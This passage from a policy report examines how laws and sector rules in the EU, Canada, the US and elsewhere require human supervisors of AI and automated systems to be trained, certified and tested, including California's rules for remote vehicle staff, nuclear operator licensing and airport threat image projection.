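The word "separately" is important because a second reviewer who simply endorses the first one's decision adds nothing. Suppose each reviewer rejects 80% of wrong matches and 10% of correct ones, the same rates as the first supervisor in the worked example. If either can block a match and their errors are independent, together they reject 96% of wrong matches and 19% of correct ones. The pair's d′ is 2.6, compared with 2.1 for one reviewer, so the rule can improve sensitivity as well as increase rejections. The gain is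 much smaller if both reviewers are fooled by the same lookalikes.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm, and police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act sets no syllabus, minimum training hours, examination or certificate for supervisors. It doesn't require a register of them either, although public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. The word "necessary" in Article 26 presumably means that a hospital needs more capable supervisors for a riskier system, but the hospital itself decides how capable they must be.

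National market surveillance authorities can investigate deployers, which must cooperate with them. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the law, fines for breaching most operators' duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An inspector who wanted to fine a deployer because a supervisor was incompetent would have no legal standard of competence to apply. It would be easier to prove that a deployer had assigned no supervisors or had given them no training.

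### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. A hospital would therefore normally have until August 2028 to meet the duty for a bleed detector. The reason given in the preamble is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

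If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that type and model without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. The Act's oversight rules could therefore cover a hospital's new product but not an older one that its radiologists use every day.

The amendment also rewrote Article 4, which concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. Since February 2025, this article has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. The 2024 wording, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, required them to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy".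 A new sentence exempts them from guaranteeing any specific level of literacy in any individual.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, somewhat exaggerates the difference when it describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The words "to their best extent" already made the old duty one of effort. But the old wording gave that effort a target, a "sufficient" level that an inspector could have asked a company to define, and the new wording does not. According to the preamble, the change was made because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. In exchange, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

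Until December 2027, Article 4 is the only general training duty in the Act that applies to supervisors, and lawmakers weakened it when they postponed the stricter duty.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for products where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify where this is the case by August 2027. The requirements it can limit do not include Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people to watch a medical device even if the Commission had relaxed the rules on designing the device for oversight.

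The amendment takes AI in machinery out of most of the Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer would then have to design an AI safety component so that people could oversee it, but the factory using it would have no duty under the AI Act to assign someone competent to do so. Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, might still require training. Civil aviation is also outside most of the Act's direct rules, but it has its own licensing system.

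### Official guidance and draft standards

The most specific official advice on testing supervisors comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency. Its guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025) grew out of a pilot with companies and is not legally binding. It recommends that everyone who interacts with a high-risk system learn how its makers met the Act's requirements, how to use the monitoring interface, and how the organisation manages risk. An evaluation should then check that people have absorbed the material, and trainers should pay special attention to new versions of the system.

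The guideline also describes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment that resembles real work. In one example, an AI system that manages insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and as a training exercise, then analyses how people responded. AESIA limits the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one.

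This comes much closer to measuring a supervisor's ability than asking for a training record does. But the guideline mentions analysing only the responses to deliberate errors, so a doctor who rejected every dose would pass. The hospital would also have to count the correct doses the doctor rejects. Even then, the doctor would probably catch a smaller share of the errors at work, where they are rarer.

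The same guideline usually recommends that a person validate every output of a high-risk system, even when there are many. This could encourage the overreliance the guideline aims to prevent, since a doctor who approves hundreds of correct doses in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

European standards may eventually settle more of these details. A provider that follows an officially listed standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, so unlike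 the Spanish guideline, it treats checking outputs afterwards as a regular form of oversight.

The draft's contents list includes clauses on testing for automation bias, training material for supervisors, and overload. The only clause title that mentions competency requirements is for people who review remote biometric matches, and another clause in that part covers keeping those reviewers independent of each other. For most other supervisors, including radiologists and hiring managers, the draft seems to standardise the training material the provider gives them but not the skills they must have. By contrast, the European standards organisations have an entire draft standard on the competence of another profession, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025).

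The oversight standard could become final fairly quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the standards organisations agreed to let key AI drafts be published after a positive vote in the public enquiry, without the usual formal vote. For human oversight, the Spanish guideline refers companies to an earlier part of the series, prEN 18229-1, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that this part now covers only logging.

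The international document ISO/IEC 42105 is also unfinished. ISO/IEC (2025) put it forward as a draft international standard in November 2025, and the German comment period ended in February 2026. It offers organisations of every type guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems. Because it is guidance, an organisation could follow it without having to prove that its supervisors reached any particular level.

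### Canada, the United States and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, is more specific about training than the AI Act. It sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact, from brief and easily reversible effects at level I to irreversible ones at level IV. Level I has no training requirement. At level II, the department must provide documentation on the system's design and functions. At level III, employees must also complete training courses. At level IV, the courses must recur, and the department must have a way to verify that employees have completed them.

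The Canadian scale ties training to potential harm, whereas the AI Act does so only through the word "necessary". Even at level IV, however, the department verifies only that employees have completed their courses, so an employee who cannot recognise wrong outputs could still satisfy the rule.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people who operate it have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be periodic and specific to the system and its use.

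The word "assessment" could make this requirement stronger than either the Canadian or the European rule. But the memorandum leaves the method and the pass mark to the agency, which could choose a test that includes real errors from the system or a short quiz at the end of an online course. The memorandum also applies only to the federal government, so it places no such duty on private hospitals or employers.

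South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers private companies. Operators of high-impact AI, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also keep documents showing what they have done to make it safe and reliable. The Act does not specify what training the supervisors need, so in this respect it requires less than Article 26 of the EU AI Act, under which supervisors must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

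| Rule | Who must be trained | In what | Who checks | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2), from December 2027 or August 2028 | People assigned to oversee high-risk systems | Whatever is "necessary" | The deployer; market surveillance authorities can investigate | None specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 4, in force | Staff and others who operate or use AI for a provider or deployer | AI literacy suited to their background and the setting | The provider or deployer; market surveillance authorities can investigate | None specified; no set level of literacy |
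| Spanish guideline, not binding | Everyone who interacts with a high-risk system | Design measures, monitoring interface, risk management | The provider or deployer | An evaluation of learning; responses to forced errors |
| Canada's directive | Federal employees who review, explain or oversee automated decisions | The system's design, function and implementation | The department | Completed courses at level III; verified completion of recurring courses at level IV |
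| US memorandum M-25-21 | People who operate high-impact federal AI | Interpreting and acting on the output; managing risks | The agency | An assessment, in a form the agency chooses |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not specified, though people must supervise high-impact AI | Not specified | The operator; the science ministry can investigate | Documents on safety measures, but no proof of competence |

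None of the binding rules requires supervisors to show an outside examiner that they can tell a system's failures from its sound outputs. The rules also require less evidence than Green's proposal would.

### Should the law leave competence to deployers?

There is a good case for leaving the content of training to deployers, because a national syllabus detailed enough to help would need thousands of versions. A radiologist checking a bleed detector and a manager checking a hiring tool need to know almost entirely different things. Even two bleed detectors can require different training. A radiologist who moved from the Danish hospital's program to the one that Chavoshi and colleagues studied would have to unlearn the habit of doubting most flags.

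An official curriculum would age quickly. A course built around the typical errors in version 1.0 of a program could mislead people who supervise version 3.0, and a public authority might take years to revise it. A general syllabus would last longer, but it would probably teach law, ethics and the basics of machine learning, which do little to help anyone spot a small bleed. Small employers would also struggle with the cost, since a clinic with three doctors can't afford to run an examination department.

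The objection is that deployers can easily produce records that show nothing about supervisors' ability. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's advice from before the amendment, says companies need no formal certification for Article 4 but should keep records of their training sessions and workshops. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as evidence of competent oversight and assume it is enough. Even if the chart shows who has the authority to intervene, it doesn't show whether that person would recognise a failure.

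*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance checks will range from simple checklists to experiments that test whether oversight works in a specific setting. A checklist might cover whether the supervisor has received adequate training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, and has a stop button. A radiologist who accepts every AI output could still pass all three checks. An experiment would reveal this problem, but it costs more, and someone has to establish the correct answers first.

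Deployers also have an interest in finding their supervisors competent. A hospital that has bought a program to save time gains little from discovering that half its radiologists supervise it poorly. If the hospital chooses the training, sets the standard for competence and judges who meets it, nobody outside has a reason to check until a patient is harmed.

The arguments for flexibility are convincing about what supervisors should learn, but much weaker as reasons not to ask for proof. A law could let each deployer design its own training and still require it to report how often its supervisors catch wrong outputs, and how often they reject sound ones, on a test built from the system they use. A new version of the system would require a new test, but the legal requirement would not go out of date.

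The cost objection remains, but providers could bear much of the burden. They already have to test their systems against known answers, and they could turn some of those cases into a shared test for all their customers, much as AESIA expects them to build the forced error mode. A small clinic would then only have to give its doctors the test, after checking that the errors were not unusually obvious and that the cases resembled its own patients.

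## Licences and permits for people who supervise automated systems

US nuclear reactor operators need a federal licence, and California requires a state permit for anyone who supervises a self-driving car under test from behind the wheel. Some sectors therefore require certification, although the general AI laws do not. How well a credential indicates a person's ability to catch a machine's failures depends on what the examiner checks, which is often a driving record or knowledge of regulations.

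### California's test drivers

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has the most detailed rules for people who supervise self-driving vehicles. The current version, from April 2026, covers three jobs. A test driver sits in the vehicle and must be ready to take over at once. A remote driver can do some or all of the driving from elsewhere. A remote assistant sends advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself.

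The test driver, whose job an Uber employee was doing in the fatal crash of 2018, is a supervisor in the plainest sense. Section 227.32 requires this person to monitor the vehicle, know the limits of its technology and be capable of operating it safely in any conditions the tests are likely to involve. Before someone can do the job, the manufacturer has to give the DMV the person's name and licence number, and the DMV has to issue a Test Vehicle Operator Permit. Under section 227.34, the manufacturer must also certify that the driver:

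- has held a valid driving licence for the past three years, has no more than one violation point and was not at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone;
- has no conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the past ten years;
- has completed the manufacturer's training programme.

The driver must continue to meet these conditions while holding the permit. The manufacturer must enrol each driver in a DMV scheme that notifies employers of changes in driving records, and immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies. Sections 227.32 to 227.40 set no renewal date for a test driver's permit, but the manufacturer must renew its own testing permit every two years.

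Section 227.36 requires an experienced driver to teach the new one, behind the wheel, what the system can and cannot do. The training must also include defensive driving practice, including recovery from hazardous situations, and must match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology. This matching makes sense because a driver in an early prototype gets plenty of practice at taking over, while a driver in a nearly finished car may see very few failures.

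However, these sections do not require the manufacturer to test what drivers have learned. The manufacturer sends the DMV an outline of the course, certifies that each driver is competent and gives the date they finished. The fees also suggest that the DMV does not examine individuals closely. An original application costs $3,600 for up to 10 vehicles and 20 test drivers, and another $50 covers up to 10 more vehicles and 20 more drivers.

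California used to require manufacturers to report every disengagement, meaning any occasion on which the vehicle left autonomous mode, even if the test driver took over only as a precaution. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers now report only the occasions when a driver took over because a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably.

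The new figures are worse evidence about the drivers, though they may well be better evidence about the cars. They count the malfunctions that drivers caught (hits, in signal detection theory) but leave out needless takeovers (false alarms). If drivers at each of two companies caught 20 malfunctions, the companies would report the same number, even if one group also took over needlessly 30 times and the other 3,000 times. The old reports would have shown a difference, though they mixed needless takeovers with routine ones, such as switching the system off at the end of a test.

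### Remote drivers and remote assistants

Remote drivers also need a state permit and must meet the same licence history conditions as test drivers. Those who drive heavy trucks must also meet federal standards for commercial drivers. The training requirements in Section 227.38 are stricter than those for test drivers, because the manufacturer must assess remote drivers as well as teach them. The assessment covers the automated driving system, the procedures for escalating a problem and the software they use.

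The manufacturer then certifies each person for specific types of task. A remote driver completes general training and assessments, then trains for a particular type of task. They may do only the tasks on their certificate. The manufacturer must keep an up-to-date list of the tasks each person may do. It must also tell the DMV how it will assess and reduce the risk of fatigue.

Section 227.40 applies the same approach to remote assistants. For example, a company might certify someone to tell a vehicle whether a road is closed, but require further training before certifying them to suggest a path around an obstacle. Assistants do not need a state permit, and their only licence requirement is "a valid driver's license". The section doesn't require three years' experience or a clean record, and it doesn't specify which country or state must have issued the licence. It also has no equivalent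 of the fatigue plan for remote drivers.

The DMV had originally proposed a permit for assistants too, but dropped the idea after commenters objected that assistants neither drive the vehicle nor take over when the system fails. The department said permits were meant to strengthen its oversight of people's driving records. It also accepted that individual permits would be a burden because assistants change jobs frequently. The summary in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) could be read to mean that assistants need permits, but the adopted text requires them only for remote drivers. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the rules for remote drivers and assistants also apply once a vehicle enters commercial service after testing.

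Test drivers have a state permit but do not have to pass any test of what they know about the system. Remote assistants must pass their employer's assessments for each type of request, although they have no permit. The assessments are probably more useful than the permit for catching failures, since a clean driving record is weak evidence that someone can recognise a software error.

But the value of the assessments depends on the company. The rules require the assessments to allow "sufficient evaluation" of a person's readiness, without setting a pass mark or specifying what the test must contain. A company could test people with recordings of difficult situations, including some in which the vehicle proposed the wrong action, or with a multiple-choice quiz about the software. Section 227.40 requires the company to tell the DMV about significant changes to the course, but not to report how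 many people passed or what mistakes they made.

### The credentials of Waymo's remote staff

Some details of how companies train these supervisors became public in 2026, when Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven self-driving vehicle companies about their remote operations. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that all remote specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, work in Texas or Pennsylvania. They must have a US driving licence and at least five years of driving history, and complete company training that includes practice and skill assessments. They work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

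The robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo told the senator in a letter that about half work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, interactions with police and other complex events.

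Waymo's assistants in the Philippines must hold a driving licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. Candidates also take drug tests and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Waymo trains the assistants on the road rules of the places where its cars operate.

Waymo requires staff to pass a certification test for each type of request. Training includes lectures on the driving system, observation of experienced staff, supervised work with the live tools and simulations that replay real events. The software gives each person access only to the features they are certified to use. Staff who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and must take remedial training. Everyone has to recertify every six months, although California's rules don't set a recertification interval.

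This is a far more specific test of the job than a state driving permit, but it covers only responding to the car's requests for help, which is only part of supervision. Waymo's assistants respond when the driving system requests help rather than watching vehicles for trouble, and most of the time the system resolves the problem itself before they answer. If the system misjudges a situation and doesn't detect its error, it sends no request and the assistants have no opportunity to catch the mistake, whereas the Danish radiologist could at least see the unmarked scans on the screen.

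Waymo measures how long its assistants take and how often they are correct, but has not published the results. A single figure for correctness could mislead. Suppose cars ask 1,000 times whether a stopped school bus has its stop sign extended, and it does in 50 cases. An assistant who always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 50 extended signs. Waymo may well analyse misses and false alarms separately, but outsiders would need both rates to judge its assistants. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide. Waymo does not describe the audit as a test of individual assistants' accuracy.

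*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo mainly for using remote assistants without US driving licences. At the other companies, all remote staff held a US licence except a few at Motional whose disabilities prevented them from getting one. The senator's staff argue that anyone who influences a vehicle on American roads should have passed an American driving test. They cite a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

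This argument has some merit, because an assistant has to know the local rules to recognise an illegal manoeuvre. But the senator's staff did not establish whether the assistant in the school bus case held a US licence. A company could also test knowledge of the rules with its own examination instead of requiring a licence. And a driving test wouldn't show whether someone can interpret a scene through a car's cameras within a few seconds. More worryingly, the car followed the wrong advice, though Waymo and its competitors all say their vehicles are designed to reject unsafe suggestions. If the cars cannot reliably do this, the assistants' accuracy matters more than California assumed when it dropped their permit.

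The line between an assistant and a driver is not always clear. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's US specialists have a tool that could move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. A company that let its staff steer vehicles in California, as Tesla does, would probably need remote driver permits for them.

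No federal standards govern these jobs. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator would introduce a bill setting requirements for remote operators' location and qualifications.

### Germany's technical supervisor and the UK's licensed operator

German law calls the remote supervisor of a driverless vehicle the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. Under the Road Traffic Act, this person can switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue on its own. The supervisor must also assess the signals the vehicle sends about its condition and take any necessary safety measures. The law does not require them to watch the vehicle all the time, so, like Waymo's assistants, they depend largely on the vehicle to detect problems.

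Section 14 of the AFGBV, the ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, sets out the supervisor's qualifications. As issued in 2022, it required either a degree in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering or a qualification as a state-certified technician, plus a driving licence for the type of vehicle. The manufacturer has to offer training on how the vehicle works and on the supervisor's duties. None of the Californian jobs requires so much formal education.

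German industry has asked the government to relax these requirements. Engineers are expensive, and a company with thousands of vehicles would need many of them. A change is also reasonable because an engineering degree might help someone understand why a sensor has failed, but it gives no practice in judging whether a proposed path around a delivery van is safe. A practical test on recorded situations would be more relevant, and a skilled driver without a degree might do better on it. But removing the degree requirement without adding such a test would leave even less evidence of competence than there is now.

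The UK, by contrast, licenses the company. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes licensed operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys in vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The Act does not create a licence for the employees who do this work, so the detailed requirements depend on regulations and the conditions of each company's licence. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

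Company licensing lets a regulator examine the whole arrangement, including staffing levels, software and shift patterns. This matters because even a talented assistant will miss things with too many vehicles to look after. However, the regulator may accept a description of the training instead of evidence that it works.

### Drones and ships

In the United States, the person who flies a small commercial drone needs a remote pilot certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Candidates take a multiple-choice test on subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures. The test does not include a flight and is not specific to any make of drone or its automatic systems. Certificate holders must complete free online training every 24 months.

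In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, usually under automatic control. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee individual flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an individual pilot certificate. The FAA would authorise the company, which would make sure its staff had the right training. A flight coordinator might therefore watch many more drones than a certified pilot does today, without holding a federal credential.

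Ships' officers hold certificates of competency under an international convention, STCW, and must normally revalidate them every five years. The convention applies to seafarers serving on board, so it does not cover someone who controls or monitors a ship from land. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, planned to close such gaps with a code for autonomous ships, voluntary from 2026 and mandatory from 2032. While it is voluntary, the code can recommend qualifications for remote operators, but the country whose flag the ship flies decides whether they are required.

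Experience at sea is useful to a remote operator, who must know how a ship behaves and what other vessels are likely to do, but it isn't enough by itself. An officer on the bridge can look out of the window and feel a change in the engine's vibration, whereas a remote operator sees only what the sensors transmit and has to recognise when they are wrong.

### Nuclear reactor operators

The licensing examination for US reactor operators comes closest to a real test of detecting machine failures. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator for a particular plant. The written examination covers the plant's control and safety systems, including their instruments, automatic features and failure modes. In the operating test, candidates must interpret alarms and instrument readings and take the right action. Part of this test takes place in a control-room simulator, where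 examiners introduce faults such as a failed instrument or pump and watch how the candidates respond.

The licence lasts six years. During that time, operators follow a requalification programme with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination at least every two years. To keep an active licence, they must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, currently seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts. Those who fall short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job. These rules address the loss of rarely used skills, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

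In simulator tests, examiners put several faults into a short session and candidates know to expect them, so a pass may overstate how many faults a person would catch after months of uneventful shifts. But an operator who cannot recognise a fault in the simulator is unlikely to recognise it at work, so the test screens out some people who are not good enough at detecting faults.

AI regulators could not simply copy this system. A reactor's conventional controls change much more slowly than AI models do, and engineers can list many of the ways those controls fail. Reactors are also relatively few, and an accident at one can be catastrophic, which justifies spending a lot on each operator. Regulators could still borrow the basic method of giving a candidate a realistic fault and seeing what they do.

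Even in nuclear power, the licensing requirement may become lighter. In October 2024 the NRC proposed a new category of operator for advanced reactors that do not need human action to stay safe. The company would train and examine these operators under an approved programme, and they would hold a general licence under the rules, so the NRC would no longer examine and license each one.

### Traders and weapons operators

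Financial firms use algorithms that can place thousands of orders before a person notices an error. In the United States, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, requires people to register as securities traders if they are mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or if they supervise this work from day to day. They must pass a general introductory test and the Series 57 examination, a multiple-choice test on trading rules, reporting and record-keeping. They then complete continuing education every year.

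The Series 57 exam could help a supervisor recognise that an algorithm is placing illegal orders, because it requires knowledge of the rules those orders would break. It has no practical test in which the candidate must find a malfunctioning algorithm among several working normally. Someone who only watches the screens, and is not responsible for designing the algorithm or supervising its design, may not need to register under this particular rule.

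The UK relies on employer certification. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, the staff a firm must certify include those who approve the use of a trading algorithm and those who monitor whether its use complies with the firm's obligations. The firm must be satisfied that each person is fit and proper to do the job before issuing a certificate, which lasts no more than 12 months. Firms therefore have to reassess these staff at least once a year, but they also decide what counts as competence. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification regime from legislation so that regulators could replace it with more flexible rules.

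Operators of autonomous weapons do not have an individual licence of this kind. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The armed services must adequately train operators and commanders in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and review the training periodically. The directive leaves the content of any test to the services. A unit could reasonably keep its test scenarios secret, since an enemy who knew which failures operators were bad at spotting could exploit them. But the public cannot judge whether the training works if the scenarios are secret.

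### Medicine

Doctors face some of the most demanding licensing requirements of any profession. In the United States, a doctor has to complete medical school, pass national examinations and train in a hospital before a state allows them to practise independently. A radiologist usually also earns a certificate from a specialist board. None of these steps requires doctors to show that they can catch the errors of a particular AI program.

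Laws that require doctors to check AI usually treat a medical licence as sufficient qualification. Since January 2025, for instance, California has barred health insurers from letting an algorithm alone deny treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case must make that decision. The law does not require them to know how the algorithm tends to go wrong.

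Utah has followed the same approach with AI that prescribes drugs. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which a program from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. These conditions specify how many decisions the physician reviews, but they do not specify any training or test in supervising the program.

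This may be adequate for the first stage, because the program can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and a doctor who knows how to treat acne can probably recognise an unsuitable one. For the weekly sample, however, the physician must look for patterns across cases, such as the program starting to overlook a particular skin condition, and a medical licence provides little evidence of that skill. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in the first 500 cases, the state cannot tell whether the program performed very well or the reviewer missed its errors. Planting a few errors in the reviewed cases, with safeguards to keep them from reaching patients, would help the state find out which.

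Federal mammography rules set a precedent for requiring doctors to train on a new technology. Doctors must complete at least eight hours of training before independently reading images from a new type of mammography, such as 3D scans. The requirement covers new ways of taking the image, so it does not apply to programs that analyse existing images. Regulators could require similar training for AI, although practice on the program's actual mistakes would be more useful than eight hours of lectures.

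### Who checks what

| Role | Who confirms competence | What they check | Renewal | Test of detecting the machine's failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver, California | Manufacturer certifies; state issues permit | Driving record; completed training | Must remain eligible; no renewal date in the sections on test drivers | Not required |
| Remote driver, California | Manufacturer certifies for each task; state issues permit | Driving record; knowledge of system and tools; readiness for the task | Must remain eligible; no fixed interval for retesting | Possible; manufacturer designs the assessment |
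| Remote assistant, California | Manufacturer certifies for each type of request | Valid driving licence; knowledge of system and tools; readiness for the request | No fixed interval; Waymo uses six months | Possible; manufacturer designs the assessment |
| Technical supervisor, Germany | Holds a required degree or technician's qualification | Engineering education; driving licence; training | Degree does not expire | No specific test |
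| Staff of a licensed operator, UK | The company, under its own licence | Depends on regulations and licence conditions | Depends on regulations | Not specified in the Act |
| Small-drone pilot, US | FAA | Aviation knowledge | Online training every 24 months | No practical test |
| Ship's officer | National maritime authority | Seafaring competence | Usually every five years | Not for remote operation |
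| Reactor operator, US | NRC | Plant knowledge; performance in a simulator | Six-year licence; yearly operating test | Yes |
| Algorithmic trading staff, US | FINRA | Market rules and reporting | Yearly continuing education | No practical test |
| Algorithmic trading staff, UK | Employer | Fitness for the job | Every 12 months | Employer decides |
| Autonomous weapons operator, US | Armed services | Training in the weapon's capabilities and limits | Periodic review of training | Services decide |
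| Doctor using AI, US | State medical board | Medical education and examinations | Varies by state | Not for AI |

In road transport, drones and advanced reactors, whether someone needs an individual credential tends to depend on how much control they have over the machine. California requires a permit for remote workers who can drive the car, but not for those who can only advise it. The FAA and the NRC have both proposed dropping individual agency examinations where the technology needs less human control. The reasoning is that people with less control can do less damage. But as machines take over more of the work, noticing and correcting their mistakes becomes a larger part of the remaining people's job, and under these proposals the agencies would stop examining people's ability to do it.

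California could fill this gap for remote assistants at little cost, because companies such as Waymo already train people on recordings of real events. The DMV could choose some of the events for each company's test and require the company to report its assistants' hit and false-alarm rates.

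## How a supervisor's ability to detect failures can be tested

A certificate is good evidence that a supervisor catches failures only if an examiner gave them a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and counted how many of each they challenged. Few supervisor licences or permits require such a test. Airports and forensic laboratories have tested detection directly for years, and their experience shows how to run such tests and when the scores can be misleading.

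### Knowledge, simulation and performance at work

A knowledge test might ask a radiologist which harmless features a bleed detector tends to flag. The test is easy to give, and a fail is informative, because someone who doesn't know that the program mistakes calcium deposits for bleeds is unlikely to look for that error. A pass is weaker evidence that the radiologist will catch errors, since the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong and followed them anyway.

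In a simulation, the supervisor looks for errors in recorded or invented cases. The examiner knows the right answers and can include rare failures without putting anyone at risk. But supervisors know they are being tested, and errors are usually far more common in the test than at work. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, so a simulation score probably overstates the share of failures a supervisor would catch at work.

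An on-the-job test inserts deliberate errors into a supervisor's normal flow of cases. The result reflects tiredness, time pressure and lapses in attention as well as skill, so this is the most relevant of these tests, though also the hardest to arrange.

European airports use all of these methods to test the people who examine X-ray images of baggage. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required these screeners to pass a theory test or panel interview, a practical test and a standardised image interpretation test. When they recertify, the authority may accept an evaluation of their performance at work instead of the practical test. Any outside body that certifies them must be independent of their employer and instructors, although an approved instructor may run the practical test. The UK version of the Commission's *Commission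 Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires screeners to recertify at least every three years and to be evaluated every six months. Screeners who do not recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months, lose their permission to do the job.

### Threat image projection

Much of the evidence about screeners' performance at work comes from threat image projection. The X-ray system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted the item. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

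Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether the resulting scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. They analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise an average screener's chance from 79% to about 85%.

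The scores are therefore related to real detection, but only fairly loosely. Screeners found a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean finding 90% of real weapons. The analysis also covered only one airport, and it used projection scores from both the six months before and the six months after each covert test. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

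A reliable score also requires many images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8 when a result has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 items per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when 82% of screeners had seen too few. The test had become less informative because the average hit rate had passed 90% and most screeners had similar scores near the maximum. Screeners may have become better at finding threats or come to recognise the images.

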